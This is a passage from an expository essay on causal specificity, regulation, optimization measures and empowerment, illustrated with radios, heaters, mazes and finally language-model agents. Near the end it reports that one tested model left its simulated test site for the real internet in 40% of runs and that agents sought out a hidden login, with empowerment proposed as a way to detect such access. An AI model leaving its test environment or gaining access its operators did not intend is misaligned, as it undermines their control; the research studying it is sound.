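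They prove that a coarse cause can never be more specific than the fine states that realize it, so it can't offer any control that those states lack. Hoel gets a different result because he changes the probabilities between levels, while they use the same ones throughout.

A coarse cause can be as specific as a fine one if the fine details make no further difference to the effect, as in the original eight-state system. Gebharter and Eronen expect this to be rare for mental states, because the coarse cause is less specific if two realizers of the same state give the effect even slightly different probabilities, such as 70% and 69%. But such a small difference would lose very little information, and a coarse explanation might well be worth that loss for its simplicity.

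### Choosing the grain

In 2017 Arnaud Pocheville, Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz suggested a rule for choosing how finely to describe a cause. As Bourrat explains it, the rule is to group the cause's values so that SPEC is as high as possible and the entropy of the cause is as low as possible. Bourrat assumes that they would treat the effect the same way. If the fine probabilities stay fixed, the rule selects Hoel's preferred two-state description of the eight-state system, because it keeps SPEC at 0.54 bits and reduces the entropy of the cause from 3 bits to 0.54. This choice does not imply that any causal influence has appeared at the coarse level.

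Bourrat objects that the best grain for one experiment may be wrong for a wider research programme. His example is a bacterial strain with four gene variants, which the rule would group into two pairs, one that confers resistance and one that doesn't. But suppose one variant from each pair confers resistance in another strain. Knowing the pair would then not help us predict resistance, and the SPEC of the pairs would fall from 1 bit to 0. Averaged over the two strains, the four separate variants have 1 bit of specificity and the pairs have half a bit.

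Bourrat therefore applies the rule to a whole class of phenomena, such as the effects of mutations on bacterial traits. He concedes that a problem remains, because each case belongs to many classes, and the appropriate grain may differ between them.

Proportionality also doesn't determine which variables to consider. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall 2014) discusses a car that crashes on a bend at 50 miles per hour but would not have crashed at 20. We could describe the cause with a variable whose values are "exactly 50" and "exactly 20", or with one whose values are "more than 30" and "not more than 30". Each variable has one value for each outcome, so both are perfectly proportional.

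Requiring the values to cover every possibility would rule out the choice between 50 and 20, but Franklin-Hall argues that it leads to explanations so abstract that they are nearly empty. In an extreme case, a variable whose two values were "conditions that make the car crash" and "conditions that don't" would be perfectly proportional but explain nothing. So a rule for choosing the grain works only if we already limit which variables are acceptable.

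### Comparing two causes of one effect

Grouping settings that have the same effect leaves SPEC unchanged, but grouping settings that have different effects can lower it and can change which of two causes ranks higher. For example, if the eight-station radio is on half of the time, its dial has 1.5 bits of specificity and its switch has 1 bit. If we record only whether the dial is in the upper or lower half of its range, the dial's specificity falls to 0.5 bits. The switch now ranks higher, but only because this description of the dial omits differences that the listener can hear.

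The grain of the effect also matters because it is part of the question, and different questions can have different correct rankings of the same causes. If we want to know only whether the radio is making any sound, the dial has 0 bits of specificity and the switch has 1. If we also want to know which station is playing, the dial is more specific than the switch.

Once we have agreed on the effect, the range of settings, their probabilities and the behaviour of the other causes, an experiment could settle which of two causes is more specific. This is a matter of fact, and renaming the states or regrouping equivalent ones would not change the answer. We can't avoid agreeing on the probabilities by assuming that all states are equally likely, because that assumption gives different results under different descriptions. The eighth state of the eight-state system has a probability of one eighth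 under the fine description, but one half under the coarse description that groups the other seven states together.

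## A room heater with a switch, a dial and a thermostat

A heater's on/off switch can change the temperature of a room a lot, and its dial can adjust it finely. The specificity measure does not depend on the size of the switch's effect and can rank the dial above the switch. A thermostat holds the room near a set point, or target temperature, whatever the weather. The set point of a good thermostat also scores high, but high specificity is not required of an optimizer, a system that brings about a narrow set of outcomes from many starting conditions. A thermostat whose set point never changes controls the temperature just as well and scores 0.

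### Size of effect and specificity

The heater model below is an invented illustration, and its figures follow from the definition of SPEC, not from published measurements. The room has 16 possible temperatures, numbered 0 to 15 and arranged in a circle, so that 0 comes after 15. Real temperatures don't form a circle, but this keeps the sums simple. The weather, D, would leave the unheated room at any of the 16 temperatures with equal probability. The heating, A, raises the temperature by some number of steps, so the result is

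E = D + A (mod 16),

where "mod 16" means that the count starts again at 0 after 15. For example, weather 10 and heating 8 give temperature 2.

The switch raises the temperature by 0 or 8 steps, where 8 is the largest possible change on this circle. The dial raises it by 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps. If the weather stays the same and all positions are equally likely, the switch selects one of two temperatures and has 1 bit of specificity, while the dial selects one of four and has 2 bits, even though its largest effect is less than half that of the switch. As with the radio's stations, SPEC ignores the distances between temperatures, so a four-position dial with steps of a hundredth of a degree would also score 2 bits.

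Size matters indirectly, however, when other causes vary too. Suppose the weather varies over a range of neighbouring values, all equally likely.

| Number of possible weathers | Switch | Dial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1.25 bits |
| 4 | 1 bit | 0.66 bits |
| 8 | 1 bit | 0.33 bits |
| 16 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With four possible weathers, the weather and the dial each contribute between 0 and 3 steps, and an observer often can't tell which contributed what. Knowing the dial's position reduces the entropy of the temperature from 2.66 bits to 2, so the dial's specificity is only 0.66 bits. The switch's is still 1 bit, because its effect is so large that the temperatures with the heating on and off don't overlap. A coarse cause with a large effect can therefore be more specific than a fine one with a small effect if the surroundings vary enough.

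In the last row, the weather alone makes every temperature equally likely, so neither control has any specificity. But the heating causes the temperature in Woodward's sense, because changing the heating would change the temperature in any given weather. The heater is therefore a counterexample, for SPEC, to the claim by Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz that "causation is equivalent to non-zero specificity", unless one measures specificity separately for each kind of weather. Simoes and colleagues dispute the same claim with an example in which an intervention changes the probabilities of two outcomes but not the entropy, so causal information gain is zero.

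### Adding a set point

A thermostat has a set point, S, and a rule that determines the heating from S and a sensor's report. Suppose the heating can now raise the temperature by any number of steps from 0 to 15, the weather again varies over all 16 values, and all 16 set points are equally likely.

Without a sensor, the rule might be A = S, which makes the set point an ordinary 16-position dial. The temperature is then D + S. The set point has 4 bits of specificity for the temperature when the weather is known, but none when the weather is averaged over.

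With a sensor that reports the weather exactly, the rule can be A = S − D. The weather then cancels out:

E = D + (S − D) = S.

The set point has 4 bits of specificity even if we don't know the weather.

A cheaper sensor might report only whether the weather is in the range 0–3, 4–7, 8–11 or 12–15, which amounts to 2 bits of information. If G is the lowest value in the reported range, the rule A = S − G gives

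E = S + (D − G).

The room's final temperature is 0 to 3 steps above the set point. Learning the set point reduces the uncertainty about the temperature from 4 bits to 2, so the set point has 2 bits of specificity. Sensors that divide the weather into two or eight ranges work the same way.

| Information from the sensor | Possible temperatures for one set point | Specificity of the set point, averaged over the weather | Specificity of the set point in a known weather | Specificity of the weather, for one set point |
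|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 16 | 0 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| 1 bit | 8 | 1 bit | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| 2 bits | 4 | 2 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 bits | 2 | 3 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 bits | 1 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits |

Each bit of sensing moves one bit of influence from the weather to the set point. The total stays at 4 bits because the set point and the weather together determine the temperature. By the chain rule,

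I(do(S);E) + I(do(D);E|do(S)) = 4 bits.

The specificity in a known weather is 4 bits in every row, so we need the average over the weather to tell whether the heater has a sensor. For the radio's dial, the average understated a listener's control, but it is more useful here because a thermostat is meant to cope with unknown weather.

The weather's score in the last column requires a fixed set point. If the set point varied at random, it alone would make every temperature equally likely, and the weather would score 0 even without a sensor.

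### The law of requisite variety

In 1956 the cyberneticist Ross Ashby described regulation as blocking the flow of information from disturbances to the variable that needs protection. In a well-regulated room, nobody can tell from the temperature whether it is hot or cold outside. Ashby also explained that regulation makes control possible, because if a regulator cancels every disturbance, whoever chooses the target has complete control over the outcome. In the heater's table, the weather's score of 0 in the last row represents perfect regulation, and the set point's score of 4 bits represents the control it makes possible.

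Ashby's *law of requisite variety* gives the minimum number of different responses a regulator needs. A table can illustrate the law. It has a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in each cell, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. A regulator with three responses can therefore produce the same outcome in at most three rows, using a different column each time. If there are nine disturbances, it can't reduce the number of outcomes below 9/3 = 3.

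The heater satisfies Ashby's condition because, at any one level of heating, different weathers give different temperatures. The law therefore limits the heater even if its sensor is perfect. With the switch's two levels, it can't reduce 16 weathers to fewer than eight temperatures, and with the dial's four positions, it can't reduce them to fewer than four. Good regulation needs both a sensor that distinguishes the disturbances and enough ways of responding to them.

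The law also has a version in terms of entropy. With R for the regulator's response,

H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R).

The first inequality holds because learning the response can't, on average, increase the uncertainty about the outcome. The second is Ashby's condition that, once we know the response, we are at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance. So a regulator can reduce the uncertainty about the outcome by at most the amount of information its responses carry about the disturbances. Varying the heating at random would increase the variety of responses but wouldn't help, because random responses carry no information about the weather.

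### How much sensing can add

Ashby's condition excludes devices that reduce uncertainty without responding to anything. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that includes them. They compare *open-loop* control, which ignores the current state of the system, with *closed-loop* control, which uses a sensor. If X is the system's initial state and C is the controller's state, their theorem is

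reduction in entropy with sensing ≤ greatest reduction without sensing + I(X;C).

They illustrate it with a system that is in state 0 or 1 and a controller that can only leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, neither action alone reduces the uncertainty about the state. A controller that senses the state can flip 1 to 0 and leave 0 alone, which removes the full bit of uncertainty.

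The heater works the same way, because each heating level only shifts all the temperatures around the circle. But open-loop control can reduce uncertainty if an action brings different states together. For example, piping water through the room from a huge tank kept at 20 degrees would bring the room close to 20 degrees from almost any starting temperature, without a sensor. Ashby included such passive protection in an extended form of the law. His example was a tortoise's shell, which blocks many different blows without detecting any of them.

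In Touchette and Lloyd's summary of their theorem, each bit of information gathered allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. This is true only if "extra" is measured from a generous baseline. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines that baseline, the open-loop term, as the greatest reduction that one fixed action could achieve from any starting distribution, including ones that never occur.

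An invented example shows why the definition matters. A room is equally likely to be very cold, cold, hot or very hot. A heater makes a cold or very cold room mild and has no effect on a room that is already mild or warmer. A cooler makes a hot or very hot room mild and has no effect on a room that is already mild or colder. Always running the heater reduces the entropy of the room's temperature from 2 bits to 1.5. If a sensor reports whether the room is on the cold side or the hot side, the right machine can always be run and the room always ends up mild, so one bit of sensing raises the entropy reduction from 0.5 bits to 2.

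This doesn't violate the theorem. If the room were equally likely to be very cold, cold or mild, the heater alone would remove log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. Adding the 1 bit from the sensor gives a limit of 2.58 bits. But starting from the room's actual states, the sensor adds more than its own 1 bit.

Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that reaches the limit. Its sensor divides a range of positions into equal cells, and its correction equals the midpoint of the reported cell. The information from the sensor and the reduction in entropy are then both log2(width of the range / width of a cell). The heater with a 2-bit sensor is a version of this controller with a range of 16 and cells of 4.

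A controller can fail to use all the information that a noisy sensor provides. Suppose that a room's deviations from the set point and the sensor's errors are both Gaussian, with standard deviations of 4 and 2 degrees. The sensor then provides ½ log2(1 + 16/4), or about 1.16 bits, by the formula for Gaussian noise. If the controller corrects for the full reading, the sensor's error replaces the room's deviation, so the standard deviation falls from 4 degrees to 2, a reduction of only 1 bit. Touchette and Lloyd show that the controller reaches the 1.16-bit limit if it corrects for only a fraction of the reading, equal to the variance of the deviations divided by the sum of the two variances. Here the fraction is 0.8, and the remaining standard deviation is about 1.8 degrees.

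If a system amplifies small differences, a controller needs a continuous supply of information just to stop them from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated this with the logistic map, a simple equation that can behave chaotically. In one of their cases, small differences grew by a factor of about 1.5 at each step, which adds about 0.59 bits of uncertainty. Keeping the state within a fixed range requires at least that much information from the sensor per step. Their controller came close to this minimum with a sensor that divided the range into cells, but not with a noisy one.

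### A lock on the heater

The researcher John Wentworth asked whether observing one more bit allows at most one more bit of optimization. Wentworth measured optimization by giving a system a random goal and asking how much the outcome reveals about that goal. For the heater, this is the specificity of the set point for the temperature under the best available rule. Like empowerment, it is a channel capacity, but from goals to outcomes instead of from actions to outcomes.

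In the heater's table, each bit of sensing adds exactly one bit of control, but Wentworth concluded that this doesn't hold in general. The counterexample is a channel that can carry a million-bit message only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while one who has seen it gets all million bits through, so 50 bits of observation add nearly a million bits of control.

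A heater with a lock has the same property. Suppose its panel accepts one of two codes, chosen at random each day with equal probability. The right code lets the user choose any of 16 temperatures, and the wrong one shuts the heater down, leaving the room recognizably unheated. A user who has to guess the code has 4 bits of control on half the days and none on the others, or 2 bits on average. A user who has seen the code has 4 bits every day, so one bit of observation adds two bits of control. With about a million possible temperatures, it would add ten.

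In these cases, one observed bit doubles the control, because a user who guesses is right half the time. Wentworth expected that one bit could at most roughly double control, plus a small extra term, because one bit of sensing can also raise control from 0 bits to 1.

*one bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a 2023 reply to Wentworth, also concludes that the gain can be arbitrarily large, but "only as long as the world is already set up" for it. The locked heater meets this condition because its maker has already built the machinery for producing 16 temperatures. The code only gives access to that machinery, much as the organizer's simple signal triggers a response that the newt's cells were already able to produce.

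The password example is also consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Suppose anyone with the password can overwrite a memory of a million random bits. If the password were known for certain, one fixed action could replace the contents with a particular message. That would remove a million bits of uncertainty without sensing, so the theorem's open-loop baseline is already at least a million bits.

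### Specificity without steering

A thermostat with a good sensor gives its set point 4 bits of specificity in unknown weather, but other causes can be specific without responding to what goes wrong. The dial of an eight-station radio has 3 bits when the radio is on. If a transmitter moves to another frequency, the dial stays where it is and the listener hears noise. A DNA sequence can have nearly 2,000 bits of specificity for its transcript, yet the polymerase copies a harmful mutation as readily as any other sequence.

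A thermostat fixed at one set point shows the opposite mismatch. If its sensor is perfect, the temperature never varies, so H(E) is 0 and no variable in the house, including the set point, has any specificity for it. Measured over its potential variation instead of its actual variation, the set point would score 4 bits, since a technician could have chosen any of 16 values. But this score measures the technician's control over the room, and the thermostat keeps the temperature constant as the weather changes even if nobody can ever adjust it.

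One could instead intervene on whether the thermostat is connected. Suppose someone disconnects it on a randomly chosen half of the days, and on those days the temperature depends only on the weather. Over all days, the temperature has an entropy of about 2.83 bits. Knowing whether the thermostat is connected leaves 0 bits of uncertainty on the days when it is and 4 bits on the days when it isn't, or 2 bits on average. The thermostat's presence therefore has only about 0.83 bits of specificity for the temperature, although connecting it removes all 4 bits of uncertainty. Like any two-state cause, it can't have more than 1 bit of specificity, however many disturbances the thermostat cancels.

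The causal information gain of Simoes and colleagues can reflect the whole reduction, because it starts from the uncertainty in the undisturbed system. Connecting the thermostat every day gives a gain of 4 − 0 = 4 bits in a house where it is normally disconnected, but 0 bits where it is normally connected, because nothing changes. Adding a tank of water that held the room at one temperature would also give a gain of 4 bits, so this measure doesn't distinguish a thermostat from passive protection either.

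### Hitting a small target

Some measures of optimization don't need a set point that varies. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed comparing the outcome with all the other possible outcomes, in order of preference. If all outcomes count equally,

optimization power = log2(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved).

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), achieving the second best of eight outcomes counts as log2(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization.

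On Yudkowsky's measure, a thermostat that always reaches its fixed set point has log2 16 = 4 bits of optimization power. If the room is one step too warm or too cold, three of the 16 temperatures are at least as good, and the power falls to log2(16/3), or about 2.4 bits. The closer the thermostat gets the room to its fixed target, the higher its optimization power.

Entropy doesn't measure how close the room's temperature is to the set point, and the four-position dial shows how much this can matter. Suppose the dial is attached to a perfect weather sensor and the set point is 0. One rule raises the temperature to the next multiple of 4, which limits the room to 0, 4, 8 and 12. Another brings the room as close to 0 as the dial allows.

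| Rule | Different temperatures that occur | Entropy removed | Average distance from the set point | Average optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heating | 16 | 0 bits | 4 steps | 1.13 bits |
| Next multiple of 4 | 4 | 2 bits | 4 steps | 1.42 bits |
| As close as possible | 13 | 0.5 bits | 2.6 steps | 1.87 bits |

The rule that aims for multiples of 4 removes as much entropy as Ashby's law permits, but on average it leaves the room no closer to the set point than no heating would. The other rule removes much less entropy but scores higher on optimization power. Control theorists can account for distance from the set point with a cost function, which assigns a penalty to each error. Delvenne and Sandberg's *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extends Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to general convex cost functions.

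Yudkowsky's measure still uses only the order of the outcomes, so it doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares it with alternatives that use a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. One of these, by Wentworth, converts the utility function into a probability distribution.

The unheated room's 1.13 bits come from chance, because the weather sometimes brings its temperature close to the set point. A single high score is therefore weak evidence of an optimizer, unless that score would be very unlikely without one. Yudkowsky's measure also requires us to know what the system prefers. Otherwise, we could give any outcome the maximum score by supposing that something preferred it to all others.

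Yudkowsky answers that assuming a preference has to improve our predictions enough to justify the added complexity. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it prefers heads adds nothing. The idea of an optimizer is useful when we can predict the result but not the steps leading to it. A thermostat fits this description, because someone who hasn't seen the weather forecast can predict the room's temperature but not how much the heater will run.

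### Recovering from disturbances

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint treats the thing doing the optimizing and the thing it acts on as one system, so for a thermostat the system includes the room.

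The fixed thermostat meets this definition, although its set point has no specificity. The rule A = S − D calculates the heating from the weather, so it would fail if someone left a window open, unless D included the window's effect. Most real thermostats measure the room's temperature and respond to any deviation from the set point, whatever the cause. A radio dial doesn't meet the definition, because nothing restores the station if someone knocks the dial.

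Flint's definition suggests measuring the specificity of the disturbance instead of the target. For any one set point, the weather has 4 bits of specificity for the temperature if the heater has no sensor, and 0 if the sensor is perfect. This test works for a set point that never changes. But thick walls or the tank of water could also reduce the weather's influence to almost nothing.

Systems with very simple behaviour can also meet the definition. A cup of coffee reaches room temperature from any hotter or colder starting point, and does so again if someone reheats it. *Defining optimization* describes this as a difficulty for most attempts at a definition. Most would count any approach to an *attractor* as optimization, where an attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system tends towards from a range of starting points. But people are mostly interested in optimization because it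 seems unusual or impressive. One could accept cooling coffee as a very simple optimizer, but then the definition wouldn't single out systems that sense their surroundings and respond.

In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a criterion for agents that would exclude the coffee. On their account, agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. Suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that every command to warm the room cools it by the same amount. An ordinary thermostat continues to follow its old rule. In the model, E = D − A, so the rule A = S − D now gives

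E = 2D − S (mod 16).

For any one set point, the weather then has 3 bits of specificity for the temperature instead of 0. The thermostat by itself doesn't meet this criterion. It might meet it if we included the process that produced the thermostat, because an engineer who knew about the wiring would have designed it differently. A self-tuning thermostat could meet the criterion without an engineer if it tested which way each command moved the temperature and changed its rule accordingly.

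| System | Specificity of its actual settings for the outcome | Returns to the target after a disturbance | Adapts if its actions have different effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-station radio dial, with the radio on | 3 bits | No | No |
| Thermostat with 16 set points | 4 bits | Yes | No |
| Thermostat with one set point | 0 bits | Yes | No |
| Cooling cup of coffee | No settings | Yes | No |
| Self-tuning thermostat with one set point | 0 bits | Yes | Yes |

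SPEC can also express part of Kenton and colleagues' criterion if we treat the wiring as the cause and the thermostat's eventual rule as the effect. If normal and reversed wiring are equally likely, the wiring has 0 bits of specificity for an ordinary thermostat's rule and 1 bit for a self-tuning thermostat's rule. The 1 bit shows only that the rule depends on the wiring. A faulty thermostat that switched to a worse rule after the rewiring would also score 1 bit, so we would still have to check whether the new rule brought the room back to the set point.

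## An agent choosing actions in a maze

An agent in a maze chooses its own actions, unlike a thermostat, whose set point someone else chooses. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure of the control those actions make possible, called *empowerment*. It is the specificity of an agent's actions for its later situation, calculated with whichever action probabilities make that specificity greatest. This removes the need to decide how probable each action is. Empowerment therefore measures the control available to an agent, not the control it uses. An agent standing still in the middle of a maze has as much empowerment as one running for the exit from the same spot.

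### The largest possible specificity

Suppose an agent carries out a sequence of n actions, A, and its sensor then reports its situation, E. Its n-step empowerment is

max I(do(A);E),

where the maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the action sequences. This is the channel capacity from the actions to the situation. Klyubin and colleagues think of the actions as a message that the agent sends through the environment to its own sensor. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction to the subject called *Empowerment*, connect it explicitly to interventions. They put a hat over the action variable and build on Ay and Polani's information flow.

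The gas burner's knob has a capacity of 3 bits even if the cook leaves it at "off" nine times out of ten, a habit that lowered its SPEC to 0.75 bits. Hoel's eight-state system has a capacity of 1 bit under both the fine and the coarse description.

The maximum covers only the agent's own actions, so the behaviour of everything else still matters, as the weather did for the heater. Salge and colleagues report the general result that, on average, an agent that can tell which state the world is in has at least as much empowerment as one that can't. Whoever calculates empowerment also has to choose the number of steps and what the sensor measures.

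### Counting cells

In a world without chance, each action sequence leads to one outcome, and empowerment is log2 of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. Suppose an agent on a grid can step in any of four directions or stay put, and has a sensor that reports its position. On an open grid, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which is 13 cells in two steps and 61 in five. From a corner, it can reach only 6 cells in two steps, because a step into a wall leaves it where it is.

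The last column of the table gives the SPEC of the actions if all sequences are equally likely.

| Start | Steps | Reachable cells | Empowerment | SPEC with equally likely sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 3.54 bits |
| Corner | 2 | 6 | 2.58 bits | 2.11 bits |
| Open grid | 5 | 61 | 5.93 bits | 5.07 bits |
| Corner | 5 | 21 | 4.39 bits | 3.26 bits |

The last two columns differ because many sequences lead to the same cell. Of the 25 two-step sequences on the open grid, five end where they started, and only one reaches the cell two steps to the north. One can get the full 3.70 bits by picking a single sequence for each of the 13 reachable cells and making those 13 sequences equally likely. In the corner, random moves do worse because many of them run into a wall.

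### When a move can fail

With noise, counting outcomes is no longer enough, and the best probabilities are usually unequal. The standard way to find them is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. As Salge and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all actions and then repeats four steps:

1. Calculate how probable each outcome is overall.
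2. For each action, calculate d, the average of log2 [p(outcome | action) / p(outcome)] over the outcomes of that action. It is large if the action's results stand out from the rest.
3. Multiply the action's probability by 2^d.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The average of d over all actions is the current estimate of the capacity, and the algorithm stops when this hardly changes.

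Suppose an agent can either stay put, which always works, or step forward, which fails half of the time. If it chooses each action with equal probability, it ends up in the new cell a quarter of the time. Then d is log2 (1 / 0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits for staying and about 0.208 bits for stepping, averaging 0.311 bits. The first update raises the probability of staying from 0.5 to 0.536. Further rounds bring it to 0.6, where d is 0.322 bits for both actions, which is the capacity. The agent's choices are therefore most informative when it steps less often than it stays.

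*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that the problem is concave, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one. The difficulty is that the number of action sequences grows rapidly with their length. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten steps.

### Boxes, walls and sensors

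Klyubin and colleagues first put a box on an open grid and calculated the agent's five-step empowerment in each cell. When the box could not move, empowerment was as low as 5.86 bits, or about 58 cells instead of 61, because the box blocked some paths. When the agent could push the box, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near it. The agent could still reach at most 61 cells, but it could choose among about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. When they removed the box's position from the sensor data, empowerment with the pushable box fell to 5.93 bits everywhere.

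They then calculated empowerment for every cell of a maze ten cells wide and ten cells long.

| Steps | Lowest empowerment | Highest empowerment | Reachable cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 2.32 bits | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 bits | 3.70 bits | 3 to 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 bits | 5.52 bits | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 bits | 6.41 bits | about 23 to 85 |

Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so empowerment roughly identified the central cells even though it was calculated only from what the agent could do in ten steps. Klyubin and colleagues point out that this relationship would no longer hold if a predator entered the maze. Being near the centre might not help then, but empowerment would reflect the danger, because a dead agent's actions all have the same effect.

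A companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), used the measure to design bodies for agents that could move around a source of some signal. An evolutionary algorithm selected for four-step empowerment. When it adjusted the sensor, agents that started near the source got sensors that reported the source's rough distance and direction, while those farther away got sensors that reported only its direction. When it adjusted the possible movements instead, it cut a repertoire of up to ten actions to two or three for agents far from the source, because extra actions don't increase empowerment if the sensor can't distinguish their effects.

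The unseen box raises the question of whether empowerment depends on what the agent knows. *Active Inference* (2026) separates *objective* empowerment, calculated from how the environment works, from *subjective* empowerment, calculated from the agent's beliefs about it. This distinction helps clarify a claim by the psychologist Alison Gopnik. According to a talk abstract from UC Irvine (2024), she argues that an agent with an accurate causal model of the world will necessarily increase its empowerment, and vice versa. Gopnik wants to use empowerment to connect machine learning with research on how children discover causes. *Empowerment and Causal Learning* bases this connection on Woodward's interventionism, in which control is also central.

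The claim is plausible for the control that an agent can use, but it doesn't hold for either definition. Objective empowerment doesn't change when the agent learns what a lever does, because the lever worked all along. Subjective empowerment falls, and becomes more accurate, when the agent learns that a lever does nothing.

### Influencing and being influenced

An agent's observations also affect its actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call the size of this effect *plasticity*. Both directions require a measure that can handle feedback, since each action may depend on earlier observations and each observation on earlier actions. They use *directed information*, which adds up, step by step, what the actions so far reveal about the next observation beyond what earlier observations already revealed:

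I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁).

Plasticity is empowerment with actions and observations swapped, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, and each one's actions are the other's observations, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment.

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent can't maximize both empowerment and plasticity at once. Empowerment is the directed information from actions to observations, and plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions. They add up to the mutual information between the two sequences, which can't exceed the entropy of either. Over ten steps, with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, the total is at most 10 bits. If the agent flips a coin for each action and the environment copies it, the agent has 10 bits of empowerment and no plasticity. If the environment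 flips the coins and the agent copies them, the agent has no empowerment and 9 bits of plasticity, since its first action comes before any observation.

Their illustration is a mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered from 0 to n, each with a light and a lever. In room i, pulling the lever changes the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin flip determines the outcome. The mouse has no control over the light in the first room, where every flash gives it new information, and complete control in the last room, where it can learn nothing new.

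The trade-off between plasticity and empowerment applies to one agent with fixed behaviour, not to the capacity an agent would have if it could behave in any way. It also holds only within the same stretch of time, so an agent can learn first and act later. Since the theorem sets only an upper limit, giving up plasticity doesn't guarantee any empowerment. If the agent and its environment don't respond to each other, the agent has neither. In a maze without chance, every agent has a plasticity of 0, even one that checks its position before each step, because its own actions determine everything it observes.

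*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) shows how to find behaviour that maximizes plasticity. In a test environment with two states and two actions, that behaviour had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. In a larger grid, the agent could cross a bridge to a room where its moves worked or to one where every move landed it in a random cell, and it headed for the random one. An agent can therefore have high plasticity where it has plenty to react to but nothing useful to learn.

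### Language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) applied the idea to programs in which a language model chooses actions such as clicking a link or calling a software tool. They wanted a way to assess an agent's abilities without designing a scored task for each one.

Their *effective empowerment* is the mutual information between an agent's action and a randomly chosen later state, given the current state, averaged over the states the agent visits under its own behaviour. This is not a channel capacity, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of quantity "on-policy empowerment". It measures variation in the agent's actual choices that makes a difference later, so it is closer to SPEC with natural frequencies than to the measure of Klyubin and colleagues.

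Estimating from text is difficult because many different sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues trained a neural network to convert descriptions into short lists of numbers and to score how well a later observation fits an earlier one. One score uses only the earlier observation, and the other also uses the action. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. On small grids and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with stacked disks, they could also calculate the exact value directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the exact values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. Without a prompt to reason before acting, the models' effective empowerment on the grid fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

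They then compared four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Their measure of success gave more credit to agents that finished sooner. On three of the four kinds of website, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and success was 0.83 to 0.94. For online shopping there was almost no correlation, perhaps because those tasks depended on reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. With all of WebArena pooled, the correlation was a modest 0.39, but measures of variety in the agents' behaviour had weaker correlations with success, from −0.04 to 0.16.

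In a customer-service test, τ-bench, the pooled correlation was 0.71 across three sizes of one model. For airline bookings, effective empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did success. For retail, effective empowerment fell with size. All three models failed nearly every task, but the smaller ones invented invalid commands that produced varied error messages, which counted as influence because they depended on the command. One model also scored high on a discussion site because in 40% of its runs it had left the test site for the real internet.

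A final experiment fits the measure better. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find the password itself. One model succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True values can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. The estimator had no information that logging in was important. This suggests the measure could help detect when an agent gains more access than its operators intended, whether or not the agent's influence serves the task.

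In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis and colleagues used empowerment as a training goal rather than as a test. They trained a coding assistant to increase its user's empowerment, as a stand-in for whatever the user wants to achieve.

### What the agent is trying to do

Empowerment doesn't depend on whether an agent has a goal. If the exit of a maze lies at the end of a long corridor, an agent that maximizes empowerment will stay away from the exit. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent won't seek a desired state unless that state happens to offer many options. Klyubin and colleagues had recommended empowerment only when everything else is equal, as a rule for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need to do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the connection between a body and its environment, not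 as a score for whatever controls the body. These defenses of empowerment therefore don't claim that it detects steering.

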